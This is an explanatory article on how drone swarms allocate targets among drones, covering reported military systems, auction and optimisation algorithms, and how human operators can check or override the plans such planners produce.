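# Human oversight of automated target and task allocation in drone swarms

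## What is a swarm allocation plan, and where can a person step in?

A drone swarm is a group of drones that share information and divide work among themselves under common command. When the swarm has more than one job, it needs an allocation plan, which specifies which drone does which task or attacks which target, and in what order. Software called the planner usually computes this plan, either on one computer or across all the drones at once. The operator is the person who supervises the swarm and may approve, edit or reject what the planner proposes.

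An allocation plan has two layers, a task list and a set of pairings. The task list gives the swarm's tasks or targets without naming any drones. Each pairing matches one drone or weapon to one task or target. If the plan is to destroy a radar truck and a fuel truck, those two targets make up the task list, and "drone 2 attacks the fuel truck" is a pairing. When a company or an official says that a human selects the targets, the statement is about the task list and doesn't specify who made the pairings.

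### Why software computes the plan

One reason is the number of possible plans. Five drones can divide five targets, one each, in 120 ways. For ten drones and ten targets the count is 3,628,800, and an operator who spent one second on each would need 42 days. The count climbs faster still when a drone can do several jobs in a row, because the order then matters too. If m drones share n tasks and each task goes to exactly one drone, there are (n + m − 1)! / (m − 1)! possible plans, which for three drones and ten tasks comes to 239,500,800. (Planners do not try them all. Auctions and optimisation methods reach a good plan by shorter routes.)

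But most swarms in combat are too small for this to be the main problem. The Ukrainian army uses swarm software from the US-based startup Swarmer, and a typical group there has one scout and two bombers, according to *Drone Swarms Go to War*, which draws on reporting by the Wall Street Journal. Any soldier could split a trench line between two bombers, but the operator can transmit to the swarm only once per minute, to reduce the risk from enemy interference. *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), by the Swedish company Scaleout, gives a speed of roughly 20 metres per second for one of the company's own drones. At that speed, a drone would cover 1.2 kilometres between messages. If the target moves in that time, or one bomber runs low on battery, the drones have to adjust the plan themselves or carry on with an outdated one.

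Speed also makes it hard for a person to step in once a plan is under way. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026) describes a Pentagon test in which three drones struck three simulated tanks within seconds, almost simultaneously. A person could have planned those strikes beforehand but could hardly have revised the plan partway through.

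### Central and distributed planning

A central planner collects the drones' information and computes the allocation. According to the defence publisher Janes, Altra, a product of the German defence company Helsing, generates the swarm plans before teams prepare and launch the drones. In distributed planning, the drones compute the allocation among themselves. Apium, a company that sells software of this kind, says in a statement reported by Janes that it has moved the swarm logic from a central control station to each vehicle. Each vehicle then makes decisions together with its neighbours and needs no constant link to the ground.

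An operator can see a whole central plan before anything happens. A distributed plan may exist only in pieces spread across the drones, so the operator may see the complete picture late or never. In Scaleout's information-sharing scheme, for example, each drone records what it detects in an onboard database and sends updates to the ground station and other drones when it has a radio link. Without a link, it stores the updates and sends them later. Two drones that are out of contact can therefore work for a while from different lists of what is on the ground, while the operator sees a third. But a distributed swarm can keep working after losing any single station, which matters a good deal under jamming.

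### Five points of intervention

A person can act on an allocation at five points, roughly in the order in which a mission reaches them:

1. Choosing the objective function, the formula by which the planner scores plans and picks the best one it finds. Somebody has to decide what a radar is worth compared with a truck, or how much a lost drone counts against a destroyed target, and usually does so before the mission starts.
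2. Approving the task list, so that the swarm attacks only these targets or searches only this area.
3. Approving each pairing, which also fixes the weapon that each target will receive.
4. Approving each weapon release, just before the attack and on the latest picture of the scene.
5. Intervening during execution: aborting an attack, striking a target off the list, or ordering replanning, which means computing a new allocation while the mission is under way.

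Human approval at one of these points can leave the others entirely to the machine. In an invented example, a mission has two armed drones and two targets. One target, worth 10 points in the objective function, is a radar truck in an open field. The other, worth 4, is a fuel truck beside an inhabited farmhouse. One drone carries a heavy charge with a 0.9 chance of destroying either truck. The other carries a light charge with a 0.85 chance of destroying the radar truck and a 0.5 chance of destroying the fuel truck. The planner multiplies each target's value by the chance of destroying it and adds up the results.

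Sending the heavy charge to the radar and the light one to the fuel truck scores 10 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.5 = 11. Swapping them scores 10 × 0.85 + 4 × 0.9 = 12.1. The planner therefore picks the swap, and the heavy charge goes off at the fuel truck, next to the farmhouse.

Suppose the operator had approved only the task list. She would have agreed to attack both trucks, perhaps assuming that the light charge would go to the one by the house. The plan would still have been consistent with everything she approved. It was feasible, meaning that it broke no constraint, and optimal, meaning that no feasible plan scored higher. But the formula did not include the farmhouse, so it could not be used to determine whether the plan was also appropriate, meaning that it served what the commander wants and the law allows.

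If she had reviewed the pairings, she could have swapped the charges back at a loss of 1.1 points, but only if her screen showed the house and the size of each charge. She still would not have known about the family car that arrives ten minutes later. If she had to approve each release, she could notice the car, but by then the light drone may already have hit the radar, leaving her to choose between the heavy charge and no attack. A penalty in the objective function for large charges near houses would have prevented the bad pairing even if nobody noticed it, but it would also affect plans in cases where the commander would have accepted the risk. An abort order helps only if it arrives, which is far from certain with one transmission a minute.

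### Practice in late 2026

The person steps in at quite different points in systems now in testing or in use. A demonstration on a Maryland farm by Auterion, a drone software company, is at one end of the range. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026) gives a Ukrainian version of Katrina Manson's August 2026 Bloomberg report on it. Five small quadcopters took off towards a working British tank from the Cold War. The operator zoomed in on the lead drone's camera feed on a handheld display, selected five separate patches of pixels on the tank, flipped up a red safety cover and pressed one button. The drones then flew the last 200 metres by themselves, each locked on its own patch, and hit the side of the tank one after another with chalk charges in place of explosives. They would have followed the tank if it had moved.

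So a person set the task list, including the aim points, and ordered the attack, while the software mainly flew the drones. It is unclear whether the operator or the software assigned each drone to its aim point, but this mattered little with five small drones and a single tank.

It is harder to tell who allocated the targets in Auterion's live-fire test in Florida in January 2026, which involved three drones and three targets. The narrator of the Pentagon's video said that the lead drone would identify what to hit. Auterion told Breaking Defense that a single human operator designated the targets and left the details to the AI. Defence Industry Europe's *Auterion demonstrates live-fire drone swarm in U.S. test* and Janes both report that the operator assigned objectives and authorised lethal effects, and the former adds that software handled navigation, formation and guidance. None of these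 sources specifies who paired each drone with a target. Some pairings can also change in flight. In *Stronger together*, Auterion's chief, Lorenz Meier, describes swarm software that attacks targets in priority order and automatically gives a lost drone's target to another drone. Whether the operator's approval covers the replacement drone is partly a question of law.

The Florida strike opened Swarm Forge, a Pentagon competition for autonomous swarms with 27 selected companies. In its June 2026 round, drones had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones. Some proposed attacking white civilian Chevrolet pickups parked outside the designated operating area, according to InternetUA's account of the Bloomberg report. A defence official suspected that the software had fallen back on earlier training with white Toyota Hiluxes in the desert. Human commanders rejected the proposals. If the planner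 treated the edge of the operating area as a constraint, these targets were infeasible as well as inappropriate.

The commanders could catch this error without knowing anything about the planner, because a civilian pickup can be recognized by sight. Pairings are harder to check. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation instead of checking it against other evidence, and most of the evidence for a pairing (battery levels, hit probabilities, the scores of rival plans) is inside the planner. An operator under time pressure may have little to look at except the recommendation. One obvious measure of automation bias is the unmodified acceptance rate, the share of proposed plans that operators approve without changes, although a very good planner would also produce a high rate.

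In a trial at Karlskoga, Sweden, in January 2026, a small drone chose its own target under rules that people had set. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей* (2026), summarising a report by the technology site TechRadar, describes how the drone flew over a snow-covered range, detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. People had defined the mission and its parameters, someone had pressed a button to start it, and a pilot stood by throughout but never took over. Amir's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (2026) notes that the drone also relied on a map that a human had drawn.

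According to Scaleout, which built the onboard software, a weighted scoring formula ranks all current detections in one list, though they may differ in type of object, number of sightings and confidence. The list changes as new detections arrive and old ones age. The top target goes to the navigation module, and if a higher-priority one comes into view during the flight, the drone can switch to it without asking anyone. Users can configure the criteria for each mission, so human judgement enters before anyone knows what the drone will find.

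The accounts of the trial differ. Scaleout names an Airolit S1 drone and lists missile launchers, command vehicles and radar vehicles as target types, while the press account describes a BAE Systems drone called ALMA and an engineering vehicle. They may describe different flights. The trial used only one drone, so there was no work to divide. It therefore shows a machine making the task list, but not pairing tasks with drones. Having a machine identify targets is also not new. The Israeli Harpy, a munition that circles until it finds a target, has been in service since the 1990s and can detect and attack radar emitters on its own.

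Swarmer's software divides work among drones in combat in Ukraine. According to *Drone Swarms Go to War*, the operator sets a search zone, orders strikes on targets marked in the scout's video, and can abort. The swarm calculates when each bomber acts from its distance to the target, remaining battery and munitions, and the bombers keep attacking until they detect that the target is destroyed. SAN's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces* likewise reports that the bombers coordinate which of them strikes and when. Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, add the chance of survival to the factors the software uses to help find the best-placed drone. They write as developers of the system and stress that the operator confirms the target and makes the final decision to engage.

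The accounts differ on when the person makes that decision. Mezha, a Ukrainian technology outlet, cites Swarmer's chief executive, Serhii Kupriienko, on a night operation in which the operator sent the search area and a command to attack the target upon detection at the start, and the drones did the rest. The person therefore approved an area and a type of action before any target was in view. In the other version, the person looks at a particular target and then orders the strike. Both may be true of different missions, and Defense One's (2025) description of the human pilots' "hands-off, supervisory role" would fit either. Nearly all of this information comes from the company or from soldiers who use its product. Still, the accounts agree that people do not approve the individual pairings.

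The Pentagon's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator would move the operator further from the details. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the US military, launched the project on 13 January 2026 with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, and offered up to $100 million in prizes (DIU, 2026). The software is meant to turn a commander's spoken or written intent into tasks for a mixed fleet of unmanned vehicles. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the warfare group, wants people to command by specifying effects, constraints, timing and priorities in plain language, without menus.

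An order in that form shapes both the task list and the objective function. One sample command from the guidance for companies tells the vehicles to hold position and conserve battery unless a threat crosses a named line. To act on it, a planner needs a figure for how much delay in reaching the threat is acceptable to save a given amount of battery. The person giving the order has not named one, so the software has to supply it, and the pairings will depend on it.

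DIU's guidance addresses the broken radio links. It requires companies to show operators realistically whether they can reach the vehicles and what the vehicles will do on their own, "preventing false assumptions of control", as Breaking Defense quotes it. Donovan also asked that the human always keep "a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why". On 19 November 2026 the department announced that it had advanced the programme, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). Its evaluation tested whether operators could task, manage and understand the vehicles across different platforms. The department will publish the results when the challenge ends, so there are no public figures yet on how well operators understood the plans the software made from their orders.

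## How do auctions, markets and optimisers decide which drone takes which target?

Suppose that three drones, A, B and C, have to attack three targets, one each, and that the objective function gives the possible pairings these values:

| Drone | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 3 |
| B | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| C | 8 | 6 | 2 |

The obvious method, known as a greedy method, is to take the best remaining pairing each time. Drone A gets target 1 for 10 points, C gets target 2 for 6, and B gets target 3 for 2, so the plan scores 18. The six possible plans score 16, 17, 18, 18, 19 and 20. The best sends A to target 2, B to target 1 and C to target 3.

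The optimal plan therefore sends A away from the target it is best at. A loses only one point by moving to target 2, but the move frees target 1 for B, which gains seven. C drops from 6 to 2, leaving the swarm two points ahead overall. An operator who looked only at drone A could easily take its assignment for a mistake.

Finding the best plan of this kind is called the linear assignment problem. Given n drones, n targets and a value aᵢⱼ for assigning drone i to target j, the planner must give each drone a different target so that the total value is as high as possible. The problem is linear because the total is a sum in which the value of one pairing does not depend on the others. Exact methods date back to the 1950s, and an ordinary laptop can solve far larger problems than today's swarms require. Designers still use other methods, partly because there may be no single computer in the swarm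 that holds all the values, and partly because many missions do not fit the linear form.

### The auction algorithm

One exact method works by putting prices on the targets. Bertsekas, in *Auction Algorithms*, explains it as a market in which people bid for objects, an idea he first proposed in 1979. With drones and targets, it runs as follows:

1. Every target starts with a price of zero. A target's net value to a drone is its value minus its current price.
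2. A drone that has no target bids for the one with the highest net value.
3. The bid raises that target's price by the gap between the drone's best and second-best net values, plus a small fixed amount, ε (epsilon).
4. The bidder takes the target. If another drone held it, that drone now has none and must bid again.
5. The auction ends when every drone has a target.

Here is the whole auction for the three drones with ε = 0.25:

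| Bid | Drone | Net value of targets 1, 2, 3 | Bids for | New price | Displaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10, 9, 3 | 1 | 1.25 | – |
| 2 | B | 7.75, 5, 2 | 1 | 4.25 | A |
| 3 | C | 3.75, 6, 2 | 2 | 2.50 | – |
| 4 | A | 5.75, 6.50, 3 | 2 | 3.50 | C |
| 5 | C | 3.75, 2.50, 2 | 1 | 5.75 | B |
| 6 | B | 3.25, 1.50, 2 | 1 | 7.25 | C |
| 7 | C | 0.75, 2.50, 2 | 2 | 4.25 | A |
| 8 | A | 2.75, 4.75, 3 | 2 | 6.25 | C |
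| 9 | C | 0.75, −0.25, 2 | 3 | 1.50 | – |

The auction ends with the 20-point plan, but the total does not rise with every bid. The two assigned drones are worth 18 points together after bid 4 and only 17 after bid 5. B has no good alternative to target 1, so its bids drive up the price until A is pushed off that target.

The ε prevents a deadlock. When a drone's two best targets are equally good, the gap in step 3 is zero, and without ε several drones could keep taking the same targets from one another forever at unchanged prices. With ε, each bid raises the target's price by at least that amount, so contested targets eventually become more expensive than one that nobody has bid for. In the example, the target without a bid is target 3, and the first bid for it ends the auction.

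This fix can make the plan worse, but only by a limited amount. At the end, each drone holds a target whose net value is within ε of the best on offer. Bertsekas shows that such a plan would be exactly optimal for a table in which the value of each of the n chosen pairings differed by at most ε. The plan's total is therefore within nε of the optimum. If all values are whole numbers, an ε below 1/n makes the plan exactly optimal, because two different totals must differ by at least one point. The example meets this limit, since nε is 0.75.

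A larger ε reduces the number of bids. With ε = 2 and the drones bidding in the same order, the auction ends after five bids, but it produces the greedy plan, worth 18. At this ε, the auction guarantees only that the plan's value will be within 6 of the best possible.

For many problems the number of bidding rounds grows roughly in proportion to the largest value divided by ε, so an auction with a small ε can be very slow. If three identical drones compete for two targets worth 100 points each while a third target is worth nothing, an ε of 0.25 leads to about 400 bids before one drone settles for the worthless target. The usual remedy is to run the auction several times with smaller and smaller values of ε, starting each run from the last prices. For a version with this scaling, Bertsekas (1988) gives a worst-case running time that grows with the number of drones times the number of possible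 pairings, times a logarithmic factor. *New Auction Algorithms for the Assignment Problem and Extensions* (Bertsekas, 2023) adds a cooperative form of bidding that detects when a group of bidders has reached an impasse and resolves it for the whole group without a price war.

The auction suits a swarm because the drones can compute their own bids. Bertsekas and David Castañon proved that it works even when bidders act at irregular times on outdated prices, and they tested this on a parallel computer with shared memory. Late messages still arrive on such a computer, but a jammed radio link may lose them altogether.

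### The contract net

Drones can also bid without keeping any prices. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes one such method, the contract net, which was developed for networks of computers. A node with a task to hand out becomes the task's manager and broadcasts an announcement with a short description of the task, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid should include and a deadline. Nodes that qualify compare the announcements they have received and bid on the one that suits them best. The manager then awards the contract. The winner may split the task and announce the parts itself, so one node can be a manager for some tasks and a contractor for others.

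If a ground station announced the three targets of the example one at a time and always took the highest bid, the plan's score would depend on the order, and nothing in the protocol favours an order that scores higher. If target 1 comes first, A wins it with a bid of 10, against 9 from B and 8 from C. C then wins target 2 with 6 against B's 5, B takes target 3, and the plan scores 18. In the order 2, 1, 3, A wins target 2 with 9, B wins target 1 with 9 against C's 8, C takes target 3, and the plan scores 20.

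Smith specified how nodes communicate and left it to the user to define a good bid. A manager may award a task as soon as a satisfactory bid arrives, and a bid that misses the deadline leads at worst to a less than ideal choice of contractor. Most of the later planners described here depend on a single number to rank tasks. Smith doubted that one number could do this, because all nodes would have to agree on what is important, and importance would have to have only one dimension.

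*Optimization-Based Automated Tasking for Complex Multi-Drone Missions* (Mendes Pedro and Schulte, 2025) considers a similar scheme for German Army helicopter pilots who would command a team of drones. Each drone sends a coordinator a bid, such as its probability of completing a subtask, and the coordinator picks a winner before moving on to the next subtask. The paper would use this decentralised approach for reconnaissance, where the planner must also work out long flight paths. For a coordinated attack, it starts with a central optimiser, because one computer can handle choosing the drone, weapon and approach speed for each target. Army pilots have yet to test the concept in a simulator.

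### Bundles and consensus

*Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) presents the consensus-based bundle algorithm, which allocates tasks without a manager by alternating between two phases. It is designed for fleets in which each vehicle may take several tasks and communicates only with its neighbours.

In the first phase, each drone builds a bundle, an ordered list of tasks. It adds the task that raises its plan's score the most, bids that gain, and repeats this until it can take no more. It skips any task if it knows of a higher bid. In the second phase, neighbours exchange their lists of the highest bid and bidder for each task. A drone that has been outbid gives up the task and everything it added to the bundle later, because it calculated those later gains assuming it would do the lost task first. The phases repeat until no list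 changes.

Suppose drone A has enough battery to reach two targets. Target 2 is worth 9 points to A if it flies there directly, but only 4 if it goes to target 1 first, because that route uses more battery. A bids 10 on target 1 and 4 on target 2, so drone C wins target 2 with a bid of 6. If another drone later bids 11 on target 1, A drops target 1 and recalculates. It can now fly directly to target 2, so it bids 9 and takes target 2 from C.

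With one task per drone, the method gives the 18-point plan in the example. All three drones bid on target 1, A wins, C outbids B on target 2, and B takes what remains. This happens because the bundle algorithm reaches the same result as a central greedy planner that keeps taking the largest remaining gain.

Choi and colleagues prove two things about the outcome. The first is that the drones settle on a conflict-free allocation, in which no two drones have the same task. This holds even if the drones have different information about the situation, because they only need to agree on the bids, not the reasons for them. However, messages must be able to get from every drone to every other, if necessary through several neighbours. If jamming splits a swarm in two, each half can reach agreement internally, and both can still send a drone to the same target.

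The second result is that the plan scores at least half as much as the best possible one. This requires stricter conditions: all the drones must have accurate information for scoring tasks, and the gain from a task must never grow because a drone has taken on other tasks. The second condition, known as diminishing marginal gain, is reasonable when tasks compete for the same battery. It fails when one task prepares for another, for example when destroying a radar makes a strike on a target behind it far more likely to succeed.

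In the worst case, a greedy allocation achieves only about half the best possible total. Suppose drone A is worth 10 on target 1 and 9.9 on target 2, while drone B is worth 9.9 on target 1 and nothing on target 2. The greedy choice sends A to target 1, which leaves B with target 2 and gives a total of 10. Sending A to target 2 and B to target 1 gives 19.8. In the three-drone example, the bundle algorithm loses only a tenth of the best possible total.

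An MIT test system for supervising unmanned vehicles used this algorithm. Cummings, How and colleagues report in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* that it planned ten tasks for four vehicles in less than a second. The operator decided which tasks belonged in the plan and approved weapon releases, and the vehicles divided the tasks among themselves. They needed only each other's bids to do this, but they also shared their routes to avoid collisions and searching the same ground twice. They could swap tasks without waiting for the operator. The planner treated the vehicles' condition as certain, so bids did not account for the chance that a vehicle would fail on the way.

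For larger groups, *Task allocation algorithm for large-scale unmanned aerial vehicle group monitoring* (Feng, 2026) describes an algorithm that combines an auction with greedy choices and divides the drones into subgroups to reduce radio traffic. In Feng's experiments, allocation took 3.9 seconds and 99.8% of the resources were in use. The high utilisation shows that few drones were idle, but a fully busy swarm can still be following a poor plan.

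### Max-sum

Max-sum uses messages about whole plans instead of bids. The software builds a graph with a node for every drone and every task, and links each drone to the tasks it could do. Each task node sends each linked drone a number for every option open to that drone. The number is the best score that the task's part of the graph could reach if the drone chose that option. For each option, the drone node then adds up the numbers from its other tasks and sends the sums back to the task. After enough rounds, each drone picks the option with the highest total.

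Ramchurn, Fischer and colleagues, in *A Study of Human-Agent Collaboration for Multi-UAV Task Allocation in Dynamic Environments*, built a simulated disaster-response system on this method. The method gives an exact answer if the graph has no loops. In the three-drone example every drone can reach every target, so the graph has loops and the software must either cut some links or accept an approximate answer. The computation at a task node also grows exponentially with the number of drones linked to it, so a base station did that part for the drones.

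Ramchurn and colleagues also let operators overrule the planner. When an operator fixes a pairing, the software deletes that drone's links to all other tasks, then uses the messages to find the best plan that keeps the pairing. If an operator assigned A to target 1, the best plan for the other two drones would be C on target 2 and B on target 3. This is the same as the greedy plan, and it scores two points less than the plan without the operator's change.

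### The weapon-target assignment problem

All the examples so far gave each target one drone. An attack planner may want to send several at the same target, and then the values no longer simply add up, because a second drone is useful only if the first one fails. Weapon-target assignment is the problem of distributing weapons over targets so that the expected surviving value of the targets is as small as possible:

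minimise Σⱼ Vⱼ · Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

Here Vⱼ is the value of target j, pᵢⱼ is the probability that weapon i destroys it, and xᵢⱼ is 1 if the planner sends weapon i to target j and 0 otherwise. The product Πᵢ multiplies the miss probabilities of all weapons sent to a target, which gives the target's chance of survival if the weapons hit or miss independently. The sum Σⱼ adds the surviving value over all targets.

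Suppose the three drones are now one-way attack drones, and there are two targets, worth 10 and 8:

| Drone | Chance of destroying target 1 (worth 10) | Chance of destroying target 2 (worth 8) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A greedy planner first sends A to target 1, where it removes 9 points of expected value. It then sends C, followed by B, to target 2, where each removes the most remaining value. The surviving value is 10 × 0.1 + 8 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 3.8. The best of the eight possible plans sends A to target 2 and the other two to target 1, which leaves 10 × 0.2 × 0.5 + 8 × 0.2 = 2.6. Once again, the optimal plan does not send A to the target where it would do the most damage.

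With three drones and two targets, a person can try all eight plans, but each additional drone multiplies the number of plans by the number of targets. Lloyd and Witsenhausen (1986) proved that the problem is NP-complete, according to *Exact and Heuristic Methods for the Weapon Target Assignment Problem* (Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues, 2003). This means that no known method solves every case in a time that grows only as a power of the problem's size. Two special cases are easy. In one, all the weapons are identical. In the other, each target may receive at most one weapon, which makes it the linear assignment problem.

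NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and exact solvers have become very good despite it. Many of them use branch and bound. The solver splits the possible plans into groups and calculates a lower bound for each, a surviving value that no plan in the group can go below. In the small case above, one group contains all the plans that send A to target 1. Even if B and C were both as effective against each target as the better of the two, the surviving value for this group could not fall below 3. Once the solver has found the plan that leaves 2.6, it can discard the group, which is half of all the plans, without checking any plan in it.

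Ahuja and colleagues wrote in 2003 that earlier exact methods could not solve problems with 20 weapons and 20 targets. Their own methods solved problems with 80 of each, and found almost optimal plans for 200 of each within seconds. By 2022, a method that replaces the curved objective with straight segments could get within 2% of the optimum in two hours for 1,500 weapons and 1,000 targets. In *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut*, Bertsimas and Paskov (2025) solve problems exactly in seconds that used to take hours, and scale up to 10,000 weapons and 10,000 targets on a laptop.

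Their method also uses prices. It treats every possible group of weapons against one target as a pattern. There are far too many patterns to list, so the solver starts with a few, finds the best mix of them and uses the result to set a price for each weapon. It then searches for a new pattern that would be worth using at those prices, adds it and repeats the process. When no such pattern is left, further steps remove any solutions that use half of one pattern and half of another.

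Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues (2026), in *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems*, ran this method and two rivals on a desktop computer. The method took about half a second with 400 weapons and 400 targets, and 184 seconds with 10,000 of each. The balance between weapons and targets mattered more than the size of the problem. For 5,000 targets, the time rose from 22 seconds with 5,000 weapons to nearly 20 minutes with 7,500. One of their shortcuts rounds nearly whole values up, which they concede does not guarantee an optimal plan, although the result is usually very close. For a swarm of ten or fifty drones, a lack of communication can still be a good reason to accept a rough plan, but computing time no longer is.

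A slower solver can be easier to supervise than the fastest one. Pytlak and colleagues found that one slower solver, which approximates the objective with straight segments, makes it much easier to add constraints. A commander who wants to forbid a heavy charge near a farmhouse needs a solver that accepts that constraint. The basic formula also has no penalty for firing, so the solver uses every weapon it has, however little the last few achieve. Pytlak and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for each weapon used.

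In a dynamic version, the defender fires some weapons, checks which targets have survived and plans again. In simulations with 400 weapons and 400 targets, three rounds roughly halved the surviving value, from about 2,460 to 1,280 in one variant, although about 40 targets survived either way. With 20 weapons against 80 targets, it made almost no difference. When replanning does help, it is because the later pairings depend on the earlier results, so nobody can review those pairings before the first shot.

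### Learned planners and language models

Learning has the most to offer in the dynamic problem. To decide how many weapons to fire now, a planner has to estimate what the rest will be worth later. An exact calculation would have to cover every combination of surviving targets, and for 60 targets there are more than a billion billion. Pytlak and colleagues describe research that trains a neural network to estimate this future value. The planner then chooses the shots that minimise the immediate surviving value plus the network's estimate. It can therefore learn to hold weapons back for a later attack, which the basic formula never does. An alternative replaces the network with a weighted sum of chosen features of the situation, which might include the number of interceptors left, and a person can at least read the weights.

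The simulations reported so far needed several hours for up to 60 weapons and 60 targets, so Pytlak and colleagues regard these methods as promising for the future and prefer to re-solve the problem with an exact solver after every round. A trained planner also gives up the guarantees. The auction's loss limit follows from its rules and holds for any numbers in the table, but a network's error depends on how closely the mission resembles its training, and no one can tell from the output alone whether a plan is the 20-point one or the 18-point one. An exact solver takes milliseconds on a problem as small as the three-drone example, so there is no reason to accept that uncertainty there.

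Language models can start from an order in ordinary words, as the Pentagon's orchestrator must. How much they weaken the guarantees of a conventional solver depends on their role in the system. If the model only translates the order into an objective function and constraints, and a conventional solver computes the plan, the solver's guarantees still hold, but only for the problem as the model wrote it. If the commander meant "protect the farmhouse" as a prohibition and the model wrote it as a small penalty, the solver may choose a plan that endangers the farmhouse.

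If a language model writes the pairings itself, the plan may not even be feasible. It could give two drones the same target, for example, which an auction cannot do. Separate software can easily catch infeasible plans by checking that each drone appears once and has the range and the weapon for its task. Establishing whether a better plan exists is much harder, and the model's explanation, however fluent, does not provide a bound on how much better another plan could be.

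### What each method leaves for a person to inspect

The planners also differ in what they can show an operator besides the finished plan. For the original three drones and three targets, the records would look like this:

| Method | Available record | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Auction algorithm | Bids and final prices | Prices of 7.25, 6.25 and 1.50 |
| Contract net | Announcements, bids and awards | For target 1: 10 from A, 9 from B, 8 from C |
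| Bundle algorithm | Highest bid and bidder for each task | A with 10, C with 6, B with 2 |
| Max-sum | Best total for each option of each drone | For A: 18 on target 1, 20 on target 2, 18 on target 3 |
| Branch and bound | Best plan found and a bound | 20 points, and no plan can exceed 20 |
| Trained network | The plan, perhaps with an estimated score | A2, B1, C3 |

The prices explain the puzzling part of the optimal plan. All three drones bid for target 1, which raises its price to 7.25. At that price, A gains no more from target 1 than from target 2. Prices can also prove that a plan is optimal or close to it. The bundle algorithm's winning bids look just as orderly, but they do not show that a 20-point plan exists.

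Max-sum's totals may be the most useful record for someone who wants to change a plan, since they show how much each override lowers the best possible score. Sending A to target 1, for example, lowers it from 20 to 18. If the graph has loops, the totals are only estimates. Ramchurn and colleagues did not show the messages to their operators, but explained in general terms how the algorithm worked and warned that its plans might differ from the operators' own.

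In a distributed swarm, the ground station has the bids only if the drones send them on, which takes up scarce radio time. According to Mendes Pedro and Schulte, the drones' individual solutions may also differ so much that no common measure of the whole team's success can be built from them. Their design for a coordinated attack uses a central planner. The pilot confirms that each target is a threat, receives a proposed plan, and then accepts it, declines it or makes small changes.

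## Can a person check a plan that they did not compute?

An operator can ask whether a plan is feasible, appropriate and optimal. Checking feasibility takes a list of constraints, and checking appropriateness takes knowledge of the situation that the planner may lack. A person can often do both without redoing the computation, even if they could not have worked out the plan in the time available. Checking optimality takes a mathematical proof, so here being unable to compute the plan does partly limit a person's ability to oversee it.

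### Feasibility

A person can check whether a plan is feasible by checking it against each constraint in turn. The operator could do this by hand for the 20-point plan in the three-drone example. With ten drones there would be more constraints to check, but each check would be no harder. She does not need to know how the planner found the plan or whether a better one exists.

Some constraints link tasks to each other or to particular times. For example, one drone may have to jam a radar before another flies past it. To check a constraint like this, the operator has to look at two parts of the plan at once.

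In *Towards a Characterization of Scheduling Task Complexity*, Karasinski, Bresina and colleagues examined which scheduling constraints give people the most trouble. NASA expects astronauts on long missions to manage their own schedules, so the researchers gave 31 people a crew's timeline. One group filled in a partly empty timeline, and the other fit new high-priority activities into a full one. There was never room for everything, so participants had to choose what to leave out. In each trial with constraints, a third or two thirds of the activities had a constraint of one type: a time window, a resource such as a communication link, a piece of equipment that only one activity could use at a time, or a rule about which of two activities came first.

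People had the most difficulty with time windows and shared equipment. With time windows, they left more of the timeline empty. With shared equipment, they typically left out about one more medium-priority activity than with ordering rules. Even so, they placed every high- and medium-priority activity in 226 of 248 trials.

The researchers also had a computer build 10,000 random schedules for each problem, to see whether the same problems were hard for it. Its difficulty ranking broadly agreed with the human one when the task was to fill in a partly empty timeline, but not when it was to repair a full one. Ordering rules were the hardest for the computer but fairly easy for people, who most likely placed the two linked activities one after the other. The study estimated computing effort by the size of the search tree, which did not correlate with any measure of human performance. How hard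 a plan is to compute may therefore be a poor guide to how hard a person will find it.

The participants were making schedules, not checking finished ones, and the software outlined in red any activity that broke a constraint. That seems a sensible way to divide the work, because software can recheck every constraint whenever the plan changes. But it cannot establish that the list of constraints is complete or that the data are accurate. If a battery reading is out of date, the software can show no violations in a plan that the drones cannot carry out.

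### Proving optimality with prices

Except in tiny cases, there are too many plans for anyone to prove one optimal by comparing it with all the others. The linear assignment problem, however, allows a quicker proof.

Suppose the operator receives the 20-point plan with a price for each target: 6.5 for target 1, 4.5 for target 2 and 0 for target 3. She subtracts each price from the values in that target's column, which leaves the following net values. The plan's pairings are in bold.

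| Drone | Target 1 (price 6.5) | Target 2 (price 4.5) | Target 3 (price 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.5 | **4.5** | 3 |
| B | **2.5** | 0.5 | 2 |
| C | 1.5 | 1.5 | **2** |

The bold number is the highest in every row, which proves that no plan scores more than 20. Every one-to-one plan uses each target once, so its prices always add up to 11, and its score is 11 plus its three net values. Those net values are at most 4.5 for A, 2.5 for B and 2 for C, which add up to 9. The highest possible score is therefore 20, and this plan reaches it. The operator has checked this with nine subtractions, without looking at the other five plans.

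The same argument works for any number of drones. Whatever prices pⱼ somebody proposes, every plan satisfies

score ≤ Σᵢ maxⱼ (aᵢⱼ − pⱼ) + Σⱼ pⱼ

The right-hand side is a ceiling that does not depend on the plan. Finding the prices that make this ceiling as low as possible is called the dual problem. The duality theorem of linear programming guarantees that the lowest ceiling equals the best score the planner could reach if it were allowed to split drones, for example by sending half of A to target 1 and half to target 2. In the linear assignment problem, splitting never helps, because every split plan is a weighted average of whole plans and cannot beat the best of them. The lowest ceiling therefore equals the score of the best whole plan, so there are always prices that can be used to prove that plan optimal.

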